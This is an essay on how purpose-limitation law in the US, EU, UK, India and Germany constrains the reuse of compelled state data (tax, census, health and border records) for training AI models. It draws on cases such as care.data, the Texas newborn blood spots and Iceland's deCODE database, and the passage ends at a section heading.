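# Function creep of compelled state data and the limits of purpose limitation for AI training

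## Data people cannot refuse to give, and why it is wanted for training AI

Function creep is a gradual change in a data system's purpose that is large enough to require an open decision but never gets one. For example, a government sets up a database for one purpose and, over the years, comes to use it for another that no legislature debated. The problem is most serious for compelled data, which is personal data that people must provide by law or to get a service they need, or that a camera or scanner captures whether or not they agree.

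When governments compel people to provide data, they usually promise to limit how it will be used. The general form of this promise is purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for a stated purpose may not be used for incompatible purposes. Legislators wrote the rule with files and databases in mind. Some governments now want to train AI models on the same records, and anyone who holds a trained model can copy it and use it long after the records were last opened.

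### How the state comes to hold the data

The law requires people to provide much of the data a state holds. Workers must declare their income to the tax authority, and households must answer the census. In England and Wales, refusing to complete the census is an offence with a fine of up to £1,000.

People must hand over other records to get something they need. American agencies collect large amounts of personal information to run programmes such as health insurance and student loans, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress. A person who claims a disability benefit must provide medical evidence and bank details, and often facts about the rest of the household. Similarly, a patient in public health care who keeps a symptom from the doctor goes without treatment for it. These disclosures are formally voluntary, but people with no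 private alternative have little real choice.

The state can capture a person's image without the person doing anything. Border officers photograph most foreign visitors to the United States, who can avoid this only by not travelling there. Police in England and Wales may photograph people under arrest without their consent, and the picture may stay on file even if the person is not convicted.

One institution can hold both compelled and volunteered data. The US Department of Veterans Affairs keeps electronic health records, which build up as veterans use the care they depend on. It also runs the Million Veteran Program, whose participants chose to give their DNA for research, according to Gulf Today's *A million veterans gave DNA to aid health research* (2025). The difference between the two collections matters because both are now part of the same AI plan.

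A promise about how data will be used matters more when people are compelled to provide the data. A customer who distrusts a shop can go elsewhere, ask for better terms or give a false date of birth. A taxpayer can't leave the tax system without leaving the country, can't negotiate terms, and commits an offence by withholding information. Without these usual pressures on whoever holds the data, people depend almost entirely on the promise. If it is broken, they find out too late to act, because they can't take back information they have already given, such as a census answer.

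A fair reply is that voters can remove a government that abuses their records, and that a public that paid for its hospitals has some claim on what the hospitals' records could teach. I think this is a strong argument for medical research. It is weaker as a protection for any one person, since elections are decided on many issues and happen after the abuse, and the visitor photographed at the border has no vote. People who lose trust also evade compulsion by avoiding the clinic or leaving a lodger off the form. That makes the records worse for their original purpose, which gives the custodian (the body that holds the data and decides who may use it) its own reason to keep the promise.

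### What training does with a record

A model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights, which determine what it puts out for any given input. Training sets those numbers. Take a model meant to predict whether a patient will need a hospital bed within a year. The training program feeds in one patient's record up to the end of 2018, and the untrained model puts the chance of admission at 20 per cent. The record for 2019 shows an admission. The program then scores the error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened: −ln(0.20), or about 1.61, where a perfect forecast would score zero. Calculus gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

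new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

After the step, the model might estimate the same patient's chance at 23 per cent, which gives an error of about 1.47. The program repeats this over a great many records, usually in batches. Language models learn the same way, except that they predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

The finished model is a file of weights, which every patient record used in training has slightly changed. It contains no table of patients, but it can store particular examples closely enough for somebody to recover them, which researchers call memorisation. Anyone who has the file can run the model on new patients without connecting to the original database, and copies keep working even if the custodian later locks or deletes the database.

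Developers who want a model for specialized material usually take a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks that nobody specified when training it, and train it further on new data. This is called fine-tuning. It usually needs far less data and computing power than the original training, and it changes the model's weights through the same kind of update.

Retrieval lets a model use records without changing its weights. When a benefits officer asks about a claimant, for example, a search program finds the claimant's file and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input, and the model composes an answer from them. The custodian can correct the file, and the next answer will draw on the correction, or can cut off access so that the search program can no longer retrieve the records. Retrieval still carries risks, since a single query can expose a whole file. And if the company that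 runs the model keeps those inputs and later trains on them, the records become training data.

Proposals to open state data to AI can involve either technique. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Data with Destiny*, a British policy essay, envisages developers being able to "easily fine-tune models" on integrated national datasets. The journalist O'Malley, in *We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library is*, favours an Open Data Institute proposal to put government data into a form that AI agents can consult for reliable facts. A data custodian could allow this kind of consultation and still refuse fine-tuning.

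### Names removed is not the same as anonymous

The risk to a person also depends on whether a record still identifies them. Identifiable data contain a name, a tax number, a face or another direct identifier. A custodian de-identifies data by removing these identifiers, often replacing them with a code so that entries about the same person can still be linked.

State records may still be traceable to individuals after names are removed. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the governor of Massachusetts in a file of state employees' hospital visits that a state agency had released without names. She matched birth date, sex and postcode against the local voter roll.

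Anonymous data are data that nobody could reasonably trace to any person. They fall outside data protection law, which tempts custodians to apply the label too loosely. A count of asthma cases by county will usually qualify, but thirty years of dated diagnoses for one patient probably won't, because hardly anyone else shares the sequence. Developers want exactly these long individual histories for training. The twelve experts whom GAO convened pointed out that adjusting or removing data to protect privacy can make an AI system perform worse.

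### What state records offer a developer

Much of the text used to train general-purpose AI models comes from the web, but the web is a poor record of ordinary lives. People write online about the illnesses they choose to discuss, and hardly anyone posts twenty years of blood-pressure readings. A national health service has those readings for nearly everybody, including people who never go online. Tax and benefit systems hold similarly long records of earnings and claims.

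These records also contain outcomes. To predict kidney failure, a developer needs old blood tests from patients whose later history is known, and a long-running health system has already recorded that history. This is the appeal of projects such as Foresight, a model that British researchers trained on health records from across England.

Joining records from different agencies makes them more useful. More than one in ten British households need help with energy bills, according to *National Data Library* (2026), a government progress update, but different parts of the public sector hold the data on earnings, benefits and energy use that would identify them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* describes stalled research and a government that struggles to target support, and calls for new national infrastructure to make better use of public data. Both the institute and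 the Entrepreneurs Network argue for wider access, so they may overstate the benefits. Still, they are right that no private company could easily assemble such data.

Much of the value of compelled state data for training AI comes from the compulsion. The records cover nearly everyone because hardly anyone could refuse. A dataset of volunteers would be smaller and would differ from the population in ways that are hard to correct.

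### Where national plans stood in late 2026

The largest American plan is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), commits the Department of Energy to building a platform that uses federal scientific datasets to train "scientific foundation models", meaning large models for a field of science that researchers can adapt to many tasks. Its named priorities include advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. Officials who briefed reporters before the signing did not suggest that medical research was a focus, according to a report carried by the news agency UNB. But the order also gives the energy secretary 120 days to plan for adding datasets from other agencies, universities and approved companies, subject to privacy law.

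By July 2026 the plan covered personal records. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs committed to using the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on its electronic health records and the Million Veteran Program's genomic data. The models are meant to detect disease and health risks earlier. The Department of Health and Human Services is to provide secure access to its health cohorts, groups of people whom researchers follow for years, for work on the causes of chronic disease. Another project would combine separate genomic and clinical datasets to find new uses for existing drugs.

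In eight months the programme went from scientific datasets to patients' files. I would not call that function creep on this evidence, because the White House announced the change openly and predicting illness in veterans is close to the purpose of treating them. But the announcement leaves important details open, including whether the department will remove identifiers first and who may use the finished models.

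Companies are involved, but neither the order nor the July announcement promises them veterans' records. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors to the programme's consortium. The order requires the energy secretary to draw up standard data-use and model-sharing agreements for outside partners, and access rules that require compliance with privacy law. GAO found in March 2026 that wider guidance from the White House budget office, which sets AI policy for federal agencies, did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that the audit office checked.

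The programme is also short of money. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported on 23 November that the platform existed and about 15 agencies had joined, but Congress had not passed the programme's 2027 funding. Both chambers had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. The programme's director, Darío Gil, said making existing datasets ready for AI would still take "a huge amount of effort".

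Britain's National Data Library is in practice a rebuilt version of data.gov.uk, the government's website for open data. The government launched it in June 2026 with over £100 million in funding, according to Global Government Forum's *UK launches National Data Library with early years kickstarter project* (2026). Lanman and Panayotova, who work on the service, explain in *The National Data Library* (2026) that it links to data that public bodies publish and does not hold the data centrally, so it is less like a store of citizens' records than its name suggests. As of October, *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026) lists helping users with data "beyond open data" only among long-term aims, which the team distinguishes from commitments. It puts hosting data and providing tools for exchanging it out of scope.

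The Library does not cover personal records, but ministers have not ruled out including them. Ian Murray, the digital minister, told O'Malley at the launch that a fully working Library would ideally bring together personal data from across the public sector for the individual's benefit. O'Malley found no current plan to share such data through the Library. An outside advisory group, which never had decision-making power, ended in September 2026, according to the government page *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026).

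British AI plans involve personal data in projects outside the National Data Library. The January *National Data Library* update describes a separate Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The service was due to begin delivery by December 2026 and to become a single secure access point for national health datasets by December 2030. Researchers can already run advanced AI models on Genomics England's data inside a secure data environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers can analyse records but not take them out. The government also has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic aimed at improving public services. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* objects that the public can see too little of how government AI systems store and process residents' data.

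### When a limit holds, holds late or gives way

Judging such plans against past experience requires a common measure of whether limits on data use hold. Suppose immigration officers ask a census bureau for addresses that households gave for statistics. The limit holds if the bureau refuses or a court blocks the transfer before any addresses are shared. It holds late if the court acts after some have been shared, and it fails if nobody stops the transfer.

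The measure is deliberately narrow and doesn't assess whether the new use was good. A limit can give way for a purpose that most people would support. Giving way isn't always function creep either, because a parliament that debates the transfer and votes for it has made the decision openly. A promise that no institution has tried to break shows very little about its strength, so the Library's present restriction to open data can't yet count as a limit that held.

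For AI training, it matters a great deal whether a limit on data use is enforced from the start or only later. A court that catches a transfer of addresses halfway can order the officers to delete their copies, but cutting off the records halfway through a training run does not undo the changes they have already made to the model's weights.

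## The purpose limitation rule and its exceptions

Under purpose limitation, a body that collects personal data must specify its purpose, and any later use must not be incompatible with that purpose. A tax office may therefore use a return for something besides assessing tax if the new use is compatible with the original one. Most of the law on the subject concerns who decides whether a new use is compatible, what standard they apply, and when no such decision is needed.

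### From consent to compatibility

The rule was stricter at first. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the report *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Many members said they had felt no great urgency at the start but grew worried as they heard from more than 100 witnesses. The report proposed that people should be able to stop an organisation from using information obtained for one purpose for another without their consent. Its draft code limited use to the system's stated purposes "as reasonably understood by the individual", so an agency could not have stretched a purpose through clever wording.

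Congress drew on the report for the Privacy Act of 1974 but changed this point. A federal agency still needs a person's written consent to disclose a record, unless one of thirteen exceptions applies. The routine use exception lets the agency disclose the record without consent if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, and the agency makes the initial judgement about compatibility. Later laws elsewhere kept compatibility as the standard.

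The Council of Europe's Convention 108 opened for signature in 1981 and was the first binding international treaty on data protection. It required "specified and legitimate purposes" and barred uses incompatible with them. It also let states depart from the rule by law to protect state security or public safety, to suppress crime, or to serve "the monetary interests of the State". The GDPR, the European Union's general data protection law, has applied since May 2018 and sets the same two requirements. Purposes must be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and a custodian may not process the data further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes".

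The requirement to specify a purpose is hard to meet in AI training because developers often can't say beforehand what a model will be useful for. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, quote several writers who wanted to drop the rule for this reason, including two who called for processing "without a pre-determined purpose". Biega and Finck disagree, partly because experiments in many areas of machine learning show diminishing returns from extra data. That evidence bears more on how much data a developer needs than on what the developer may do with it. Their complaints about weak enforcement and a lack of concrete guidance seem more relevant. A custodian can, for example, state its purpose as "improving public services", which would cover almost any model.

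### Routine use in the United States

*Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (govinfo) defines a routine use as the disclosure of a record for a purpose "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". The name is misleading because a routine use has nothing to do with an agency's daily routine. Barnes and Bernstein (2026) call the exception a "policy escape valve" for disclosures where asking for consent won't work (*The “Routine Use” Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974*).

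To add a routine use, an agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that names the recipients and the purpose. It also reports the change to the White House budget office and congressional committees, and waits 30 days for public comments. The agency must consider the comments but, as Barnes and Bernstein point out, doesn't have to answer them. It also doesn't have to write to the people whose data it already holds. A person who filled in a form in 2015 would learn about a new use only by following the Federal Register.

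The Act does not define "compatible", and courts have read it in different ways. In a leading 1989 case, described in the Department of Justice's overview of the case law, Navy investigators had sent records of an unfinished criminal inquiry into a Marine reservist to his civilian employer. A federal appeals court held that the disclosure was incompatible with the reason for gathering the records, and required "some meaningful degree of convergence" between the purposes of disclosure and collection. Four years later the appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied a much looser test when it allowed an agency to give employee data to a union. It reasoned that, in ordinary usage, a disclosure is compatible if it does not actually frustrate the original purpose. That reading matters because anyone suing over a wrongful disclosure may do so in Washington, though at least one trial judge there has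 confined that reading to labour disputes.

Police can get records even more easily, because courts have regularly upheld routine uses that let agencies pass on records indicating a possible crime, whatever the agency originally collected them for. The World Privacy Forum's *From the Filing Cabinet to the Cloud* concludes that the compatibility standard "did not effectively limit disclosures". The Department of Justice sees a recent trend towards narrower readings of the standard, so this criticism may fit the Act's early decades better than its later ones.

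The standard has gaps that matter for AI. It applies only when a record leaves the agency, and courts treat a whole department as one agency. Within the department, employees can get a record if they need it for their official duties, even if those duties are not compatible with the reason for collecting it. The Department of Veterans Affairs could therefore probably train a model on its own patients' files without publishing a new routine use. Even sending the files to the Energy Department's supercomputers might not require one, because guidance from 1975 treats some transfers under support agreements between agencies as internal. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, which leaves out most of the foreign visitors officers photograph at the border.

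Whether an analysis of records needs public notice may also depend on where the AI model runs. In February 2025, staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, were feeding sensitive Education Department data into an AI system. In *Using AI to Improve the Government*, Frazier (2025) argued that this probably counted as disclosure, because the company behind the system gained access to the records, and that no routine use published by the department covered it. He thought the question would be harder to decide if the model ran on the government's own computers. His argument also depended on treating DOGE's staff as outsiders to the department, which the government disputed.

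### The European factors

Under Article 6(4) of the GDPR, a custodian that wants to reuse data without consent, and without a statute authorising the new use, must consider at least five factors:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the custodian
- the nature of the data, and in particular whether they concern health, criminal convictions or other sensitive matters
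- the possible consequences for the people concerned
- the safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

The article doesn't weight or rank the factors. The custodian makes the first assessment, though a regulator or court may later reject it. Custodians can control some factors better than others. A health service can't change the fact that its files describe illness, but it can buy better encryption. Under a balancing test, good security may make up for a weak link between the purposes.

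The factor on context is hard to apply to compelled data. One could argue that the original purpose should be read narrowly when a person had no choice about providing the data. A custodian could reply that people know public bodies serve many public ends and expect them to share information. The text supports either argument, so the outcome depends heavily on who makes the assessment.

### Research and statistics

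Article 5(1)(b) creates a presumption in favour of research. Further processing for scientific or historical research, for statistics, or for archiving in the public interest shall "not be considered to be incompatible with the initial purposes". The custodian does not have to weigh the five factors but must meet the conditions of Article 89. These require safeguards that keep the use of personal data to a minimum, and researchers must work without identifying anyone if they can.

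It is harder to say whether training a model counts as research. The GDPR's preamble gives research a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company could argue that building a model qualifies. But it would be a stretch to call a helpline research because it contains a model. The project has to aim at knowledge in some form, and a public body that wants a cheaper call centre is mostly trying to save money.

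The preamble stops developers from relying on statistical purposes in many cases, though these otherwise look more promising because a model's weights are in a sense a summary of many records. Nobody may use statistical results, or the personal data behind them, to support decisions about a particular person. For example, researchers might rely on the presumption to train the model described earlier, which predicts whether a patient will need a hospital bed, if they want to learn what drives admissions across a population. A hospital that then runs the model on one patient to decide on her care needs a separate justification.

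American law similarly allows an agency to release records without consent if the recipient promises in writing to use them solely for statistical research or reporting, and the records are in a form that does not identify individuals.

### Restriction by statute

A legislature can also authorise an incompatible use. Article 6(4) exempts reuse based on EU or national law, if that law is a "necessary and proportionate measure in a democratic society" for one of the aims in Article 23. These include national security, public security, preventing and prosecuting crime, taxation, public health and social security. Article 23 also lets legislatures restrict people's data rights more generally, but the restricting law must respect the essence of fundamental rights and, where relevant, set out its purposes, the types of data and the safeguards against abuse.

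A Swedish case that reached the EU's Court of Justice in 2023 shows how this works for compelled data. Swedish tax law required building firms to keep registers of who was on site, so that tax inspectors could check for undeclared work. In a dispute over a building bill, one side wanted the register as evidence of hours worked. The Court held that this was a new purpose, and that a national court could order disclosure if the law behind the order was necessary and proportionate. A statute thus replaced the compatibility test, but the Swedish court still had to weigh the workers' interests in the particular case.

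### Britain's automatic list

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 6(4) with a new Article 8A. The change took effect on 5 February 2026 under the Act's Commencement No. 6 regulations. The five factors are almost unchanged, but a custodian now applies them only if the new use is not on a list of uses that the law automatically treats as compatible.

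The list includes uses to which the person consents, research and statistics with safeguards, and steps to comply with data protection principles. It also covers uses authorised by law for certain public aims, and any use that meets a condition in a new Annex 2. The UK regulator's *Schedules* (ICO, 2025) sets out nine such conditions, including detecting or preventing crime, assessing or collecting tax, protecting public security, responding to emergencies, safeguarding vulnerable people and complying with a legal obligation.

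According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a use that meets one of these conditions needs no other authorisation in law. This is the main difference from the EU, where a custodian that wants to skip the balancing test for crime prevention must find a law that permits the reuse. In Britain, the Annex gives every custodian a general permission in advance. Ministers can add conditions by regulation only if they consider them necessary for one of the listed public aims, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

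ICO's *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?* advises that reuse under these conditions must be a targeted and proportionate way of achieving the purpose, and that an intrusive use isn't necessary if the custodian has a less intrusive option. The custodian also needs a separate lawful basis for the new use. One condition covers answering another body's request for data it needs for its public tasks. Public authorities can't use this condition when performing their own tasks, so a tax office could not rely on it.

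People who consent to give their information have more protection against new uses of it than people who are compelled to provide it. ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse of personal information* sets out the rules according to how the custodian first obtained the data. If people consented, research is not automatically compatible, and most Annex 2 conditions apply only where the custodian can't reasonably be expected to ask for consent again. These restrictions don't apply if the custodian relied on any other basis, such as a legal duty or a public task. The distinction has some logic, because consent covers particular uses and compulsion sets no such limit. But the result is odd, because people who had to hand over their data depend more on the promise that it won't be used for something else.

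### India's closed list

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no compatibility test. An organisation may process personal data only with consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" in section 7. That list is closed, so an organisation can't justify another use by arguing that it is compatible with the original purpose. Rules issued in November 2025 gave organisations eighteen months to prepare before these provisions apply.

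Several items on the list allow public bodies to use data. They may use it to provide subsidies, benefits, services, certificates, licences and permits, drawing on existing state databases that the central government designates. They may also process data for the security of the state, or to perform "any function under any law for the time being in force in India". Other items cover duties to disclose information to the state, court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics and disasters. A separate exemption covers research and statistics that do not lead to decisions about a particular person.

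The list of exceptions is closed, but the exception for statutory functions covers roughly any function that legislation assigns. A ministry that wants to train a model on compelled records has to connect the training to a function that some law gives it, and most ministries have many such functions.

### The German fresh-collection test

German constitutional law goes further by limiting the legislature too. This limit rests on a right to informational self-determination, meaning a person's control over the use of data about them, which the Federal Constitutional Court recognised in its census judgment of 1983. The Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 14 July 1999*, on telecommunications surveillance by the foreign intelligence service, required the legislature to limit the use of intercepted information to the purpose that had justified collecting it.

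The Federal Constitutional Court set out the present test in detail in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 20 April 2016*, on the powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office. It accepted covert surveillance against terrorism in principle but found parts of the law disproportionate. The Court held that an authority stays within the original purpose if it reuses data for the same task and to protect the same interests, and it may generally use the data as leads in new inquiries. Any other reuse is a change of purpose, which a law may permit only if the state could constitutionally have collected the data afresh for the new purpose by comparably intrusive means. In a later decision on scanning number plates, which the surveillance research project GUARDINT hosts in translation, the Court called this "established case-law".

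Suppose the police bug a suspect's phone to stop a bombing and overhear somebody admit to dodging train fares. No court would let them bug a phone over train fares, so they may not pass the recording to the fare inspectors. If they overhear a plan for a murder, they may use it, because a murder plot could have justified the bugging. The Court relaxed the requirement that the new use meet the same threshold of danger as the original surveillance. It is usually enough that the data offer a concrete lead on a comparably serious matter. The full threshold still applies to data from bugged homes and hacked computers. Two of the eight judges dissented, arguing that the majority left the legislature too little room.

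Later rulings extended this to databases and software. In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court applied the test to data that police and intelligence services share, and treated data-mining in their joint database as a further intrusion that only particularly weighty interests could justify. In *Automated data analysis* (2023), it found that laws from Hesse and Hamburg letting police run software across their stored records were unconstitutional. It held that such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data the software uses, even though the police already hold the data. The severity of the interference depends partly on how intrusive the original collection was.

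Parliament has had difficulty meeting the test. It rewrote the Federal Criminal Police Office Act in 2017 to implement the 2016 judgment, but in October 2024 the Court found parts of the new version unconstitutional too, including a power to keep personal data in police systems (Federal Constitutional Court, *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection*, 2024). The civil rights group GFF, which brought the complaints against Hesse and Hamburg, lists two more complaints as pending against police data analysis laws in Bavaria and Hesse.

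### A tax helpline, then a police tool

Suppose a tax office fine-tunes a model on millions of letters from taxpayers so that it can answer questions on the office's helpline. The office then offers a copy to the police, who want to search seized messages for signs of undeclared income. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) argue in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that the question of legal basis changes each time a system does something new with information, such as drawing inferences from it or acting on it. That is a good reason to consider the fine-tuning and the offer to the police separately.

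Assume that somebody could recover passages of the letters from the model, so that handing it over also hands over personal data. European regulators leave that question for case-by-case assessment. Under Article 6(4), the factors would then look roughly like this:

| Factor | Training the helpline model | Giving the model to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, since staff read the letters in order to answer taxpayers | Weak, except where a letter concerns tax crime |
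| Context | Taxpayers had to deal with the office and expected it to read their letters | Taxpayers had no reason to expect that their letters would help detectives |
| Nature of the data | Explanations of late payment often mention illness, debt or divorce | The same, and some letters admit to offences |
| Consequences | Small, unless the model repeats a letter to a caller | Possible criminal investigation |
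| Safeguards | The office can remove names, test for leaks and keep the model in-house | The office loses control of the copy |

The helpline probably passes if the safeguards are real. Without them, the sensitive contents of the letters could make it fail. The office would also need a legal ground for processing health information. The research presumption wouldn't help, because the office is building a service.

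The German test leads to a similar answer for a different reason. Answering taxpayers is already part of the office's task, so training the helpline arguably stays within the original purpose, and the office would not have to show that it could collect the letters afresh for training. Germany's Fiscal Code also allows tax authorities to reuse personal data where this is necessary to develop, check or change their own automated procedures. If a court did treat training as a new purpose, the office would have to show that the state could compel people to hand over such letters to build a helpline. That would be harder, because letters from volunteers or invented letters might be enough.

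The two tests differ on transfers to the police. The factors in Article 6(4) weigh against the transfer but don't rule it out. The office could strip out more details, restrict who may use the model, log every query and argue that the factors now favoured the transfer. If that failed, a national parliament could pass a law authorising the transfer to fight crime. The five factors would then no longer apply, and a court would decide whether the law was necessary and proportionate. In Britain the office could rely directly on the crime condition in Annex 2 by showing that the transfer was necessary, though tax officials there have a separate statutory duty of confidentiality.

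Under the German test, the police would have to show that the state could constitutionally make every taxpayer hand over their correspondence, without suspecting any of them, to build a tool for detectives. The state almost certainly could not, and a statute authorising the transfer would fail for the same reason. Better logging doesn't answer this main objection. The test might well let the police have one suspect's letters in a serious fraud case, because investigators could have seized those letters directly. It is stricter about the model because the model draws on everyone's letters.

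The Court developed the test for surveillance records and police databases, so one could reasonably object to applying it here. Detectives who use the model may never read the letters. If the weights contain no information about any taxpayer, the police receive a tool but no data, and the test may not apply to the transfer at all. The 2023 ruling partly answers this objection, because the Court found that the analysis itself was an interference, before anybody acted on the results. The ruling doesn't settle whether training counts as that kind of analysis.

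### A default with a floor under it

Purpose limitation is best understood as a default that binds officials until someone with authority lifts it. The legal systems differ mainly in who has that authority. The British Parliament has lifted it in advance for a list of public purposes and lets ministers propose more. India's Parliament can widen the state's permitted uses by giving a ministry a new function. In the EU, national legislatures can also lift it, but courts may strike down a law that goes further than necessary, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights itself requires that personal data be processed for specified purposes.

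Germany comes closest to prohibiting reuse, because the legislature must meet the same test as the police. But the test allows the state to reuse data whenever it could justify collecting them again for the new purpose, so stronger powers to collect permit more reuse. American law restricts reuse the least. Separate secrecy laws protect taxpayers, but for most other federal records an agency can add a new purpose by finding it compatible with the original one, publishing a notice and waiting thirty days.

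## Consent and opt-outs when collection is compulsory

Officials, legislators and courts mostly decide whether data can be used beyond the purpose it was collected for. Sometimes the people in the records can also consent or opt out, and governments often cite that choice when they defend a new use. How much control the choice gives people depends largely on what the custodian does with the records of those who never respond.

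### Who has to say yes

Suppose a hospital wants to let a university study its patients' blood tests. If it relies on consent, it asks each patient and shares only the records of those who agree. With an opt-out, it shares every record except those of patients who object. With notice alone, it tells patients about the study and goes ahead even if they object. Under collective authorisation, a body that represents the patients decides for all of them. A legislature can give this authorisation by passing a statute. A representative body, such as a doctors' association, can give it if the hospital agrees to follow the body's decision, but the hospital can later withdraw from that agreement unless the law makes it binding.

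Most people do nothing when an official letter arrives, so the default usually determines whether their data is included. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data and samples from half a million British volunteers, included only people who agreed to join. It invited about 9.2 million people between 2006 and 2010, and about 5.5 per cent joined. The health service includes patients by default, and coincidentally 5.5 per cent have a national opt-out from the use of their health records, according to *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* (2026) by the medical confidentiality campaign group medConfidential. The group adds that in polls up to 20 per cent of people think they have opted out.

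### When consent to a public body is free

Under the GDPR, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a person must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The regulation's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as the main example. Someone who depends on an office for a pension or a visa can't be sure they can safely refuse its request. European regulators do accept consent given to public authorities in some cases, such as when a council asks residents to sign up for emails about roadworks, because those who decline lose nothing and can read the same news on its website.

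People who were compelled to give the state their data can still consent to its later use for AI training, depending on what would happen to them if they refused. If a tax office puts a tick-box about AI training on the tax return itself, next to the warning about penalties, many people will tick it to stay out of trouble. If the office writes to them after it has settled the year's tax, and inspectors never learn who refused, their consent can be genuine.

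People asked to consent to the reuse of compelled data have little bargaining power, because the office already holds their records and may be able to reuse them on another legal ground if too many people refuse. Consent must also be specific. The GDPR's preamble lets people agree to "certain areas of scientific research" when researchers can't yet name every project, which might cover a model for predicting heart disease. It is hard to see how this provision could cover a general-purpose model, because nobody has fixed its uses.

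### Two English plans that stopped

In January 2014 NHS England began sending a leaflet to 26.5 million households about care.data, its plan to copy coded records from every family doctor's practice into a national database and link them to hospital records. Coded records list diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but leave out the doctor's written notes. Patients who objected had to tell their practice, but the leaflet contained no opt-out form. In a BBC poll, fewer than a third of adults remembered receiving it.

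Doctors and campaigners protested, and NHS England postponed the collection in February 2014. It then chose a few pilot areas but never extracted their records. By early 2016, about 1.2 million people had objected to the national information centre passing on their identifiable data. Ministers closed the programme in July 2016 after a review by Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on confidentiality.

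The information centre, by then renamed NHS Digital, tried again in May 2021, when it announced a daily collection of GP records to begin on 1 July. This gave patients about six weeks to object. More than a million people registered a national opt-out in June alone. Ministers moved the start to September and then dropped the date. They promised not to begin until patients who opted out later could have their data deleted and researchers could work in a secure data environment. The collection never began, and the technical standard for suppliers, NHS England's *GP Data for Planning and Research v1.0.1*, now has the status "Retired".

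The limit held both times, since no records moved. But many of the people who objected in June 2021 had used the national opt-out, which wouldn't have kept them out of the database. It restricts the use of confidential information for research and planning after it leaves the practice. To stop a record leaving at all, a patient had to register a separate Type 1 objection with the practice.

The national opt-out, which began in 2018, also excludes de-identified data because it is based on the English duty of confidentiality, which is older than data protection law and separate from it. The Court of Appeal held in 1999 that pharmacists did not breach this duty by selling prescription data without patients' names. Caldicott's review applied the same principle to the opt-out, so it covers only information that is both confidential and identifiable. Once the custodian has removed the identifiers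 to the required standard, neither the duty nor the opt-out applies. Patients who don't want researchers to use their history in any form have no national way to refuse.

The exclusion makes sense if removing names protects people, but experts disagree about whether it does. The chair of UK Biobank's oversight committee assured volunteers in a letter that researchers receive no directly or indirectly identifiable information (UK Biobank, 2026). Rocher and Morley (2026) counter in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification. According to medConfidential, journalists at the Guardian matched volunteers to their full hospital histories using other information in the dataset. Someone who knows the date of a neighbour's hip operation may need little more to find that neighbour's record. Hospital patients with a national opt-out tried to refuse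 this kind of risk, whereas UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to some of it.

### Newborn blood and an Icelandic database

American hospitals prick the heels of nearly all newborns to test for rare diseases, usually because state law requires it. The test leaves dried spots of blood on a card. From 2002 Texas kept the cards indefinitely and let researchers use them without asking the parents. Five parents sued in 2009. The state settled that December, before any appeals court ruled, and destroyed about 5.3 million samples. Reporters then learned that Texas had already given some 800 samples to a military laboratory that was building a DNA database for identifying people. The settlement came too late to prevent that transfer, and destroying the cards could not recover those samples. Texas later changed its law to require a parent's consent for long-term storage.

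Parents in Michigan had less success in court. They sued in 2018 because the state kept newborn blood spots for up to a hundred years. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let their claims about storage go ahead. The state agreed in 2022 to destroy more than three million spots, and the trial judge later found the retention of others unconstitutional. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2025, rejecting the parents' arguments that storage violated their right to direct their children's medical care and was an unreasonable seizure. The case therefore left no constitutional rule that would bind another state.

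In 1998, Iceland's parliament passed a law allowing a private company, deCODE genetics, to build a database from the whole country's medical records. The law presumed that patients agreed unless they objected. About 20,000 people objected, some 7 per cent of the population, and the project continued. Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir then tried to keep her dead father's records out of the database, but officials refused on the ground that she couldn't opt out for him.

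The Supreme Court ruled in her favour in November 2003. It agreed that she couldn't act in her father's place, but held that she had her own privacy interest because his records could reveal hereditary traits that she might share. It also found that encrypting the identity numbers was not enough, since other details could still identify people, and that the law left too many safeguards to officials. deCODE never built the database. An individual opt-out works poorly for facts that relatives have in common, because a father's file still reveals some information about a daughter who opts out.

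### The pandemic-only dataset

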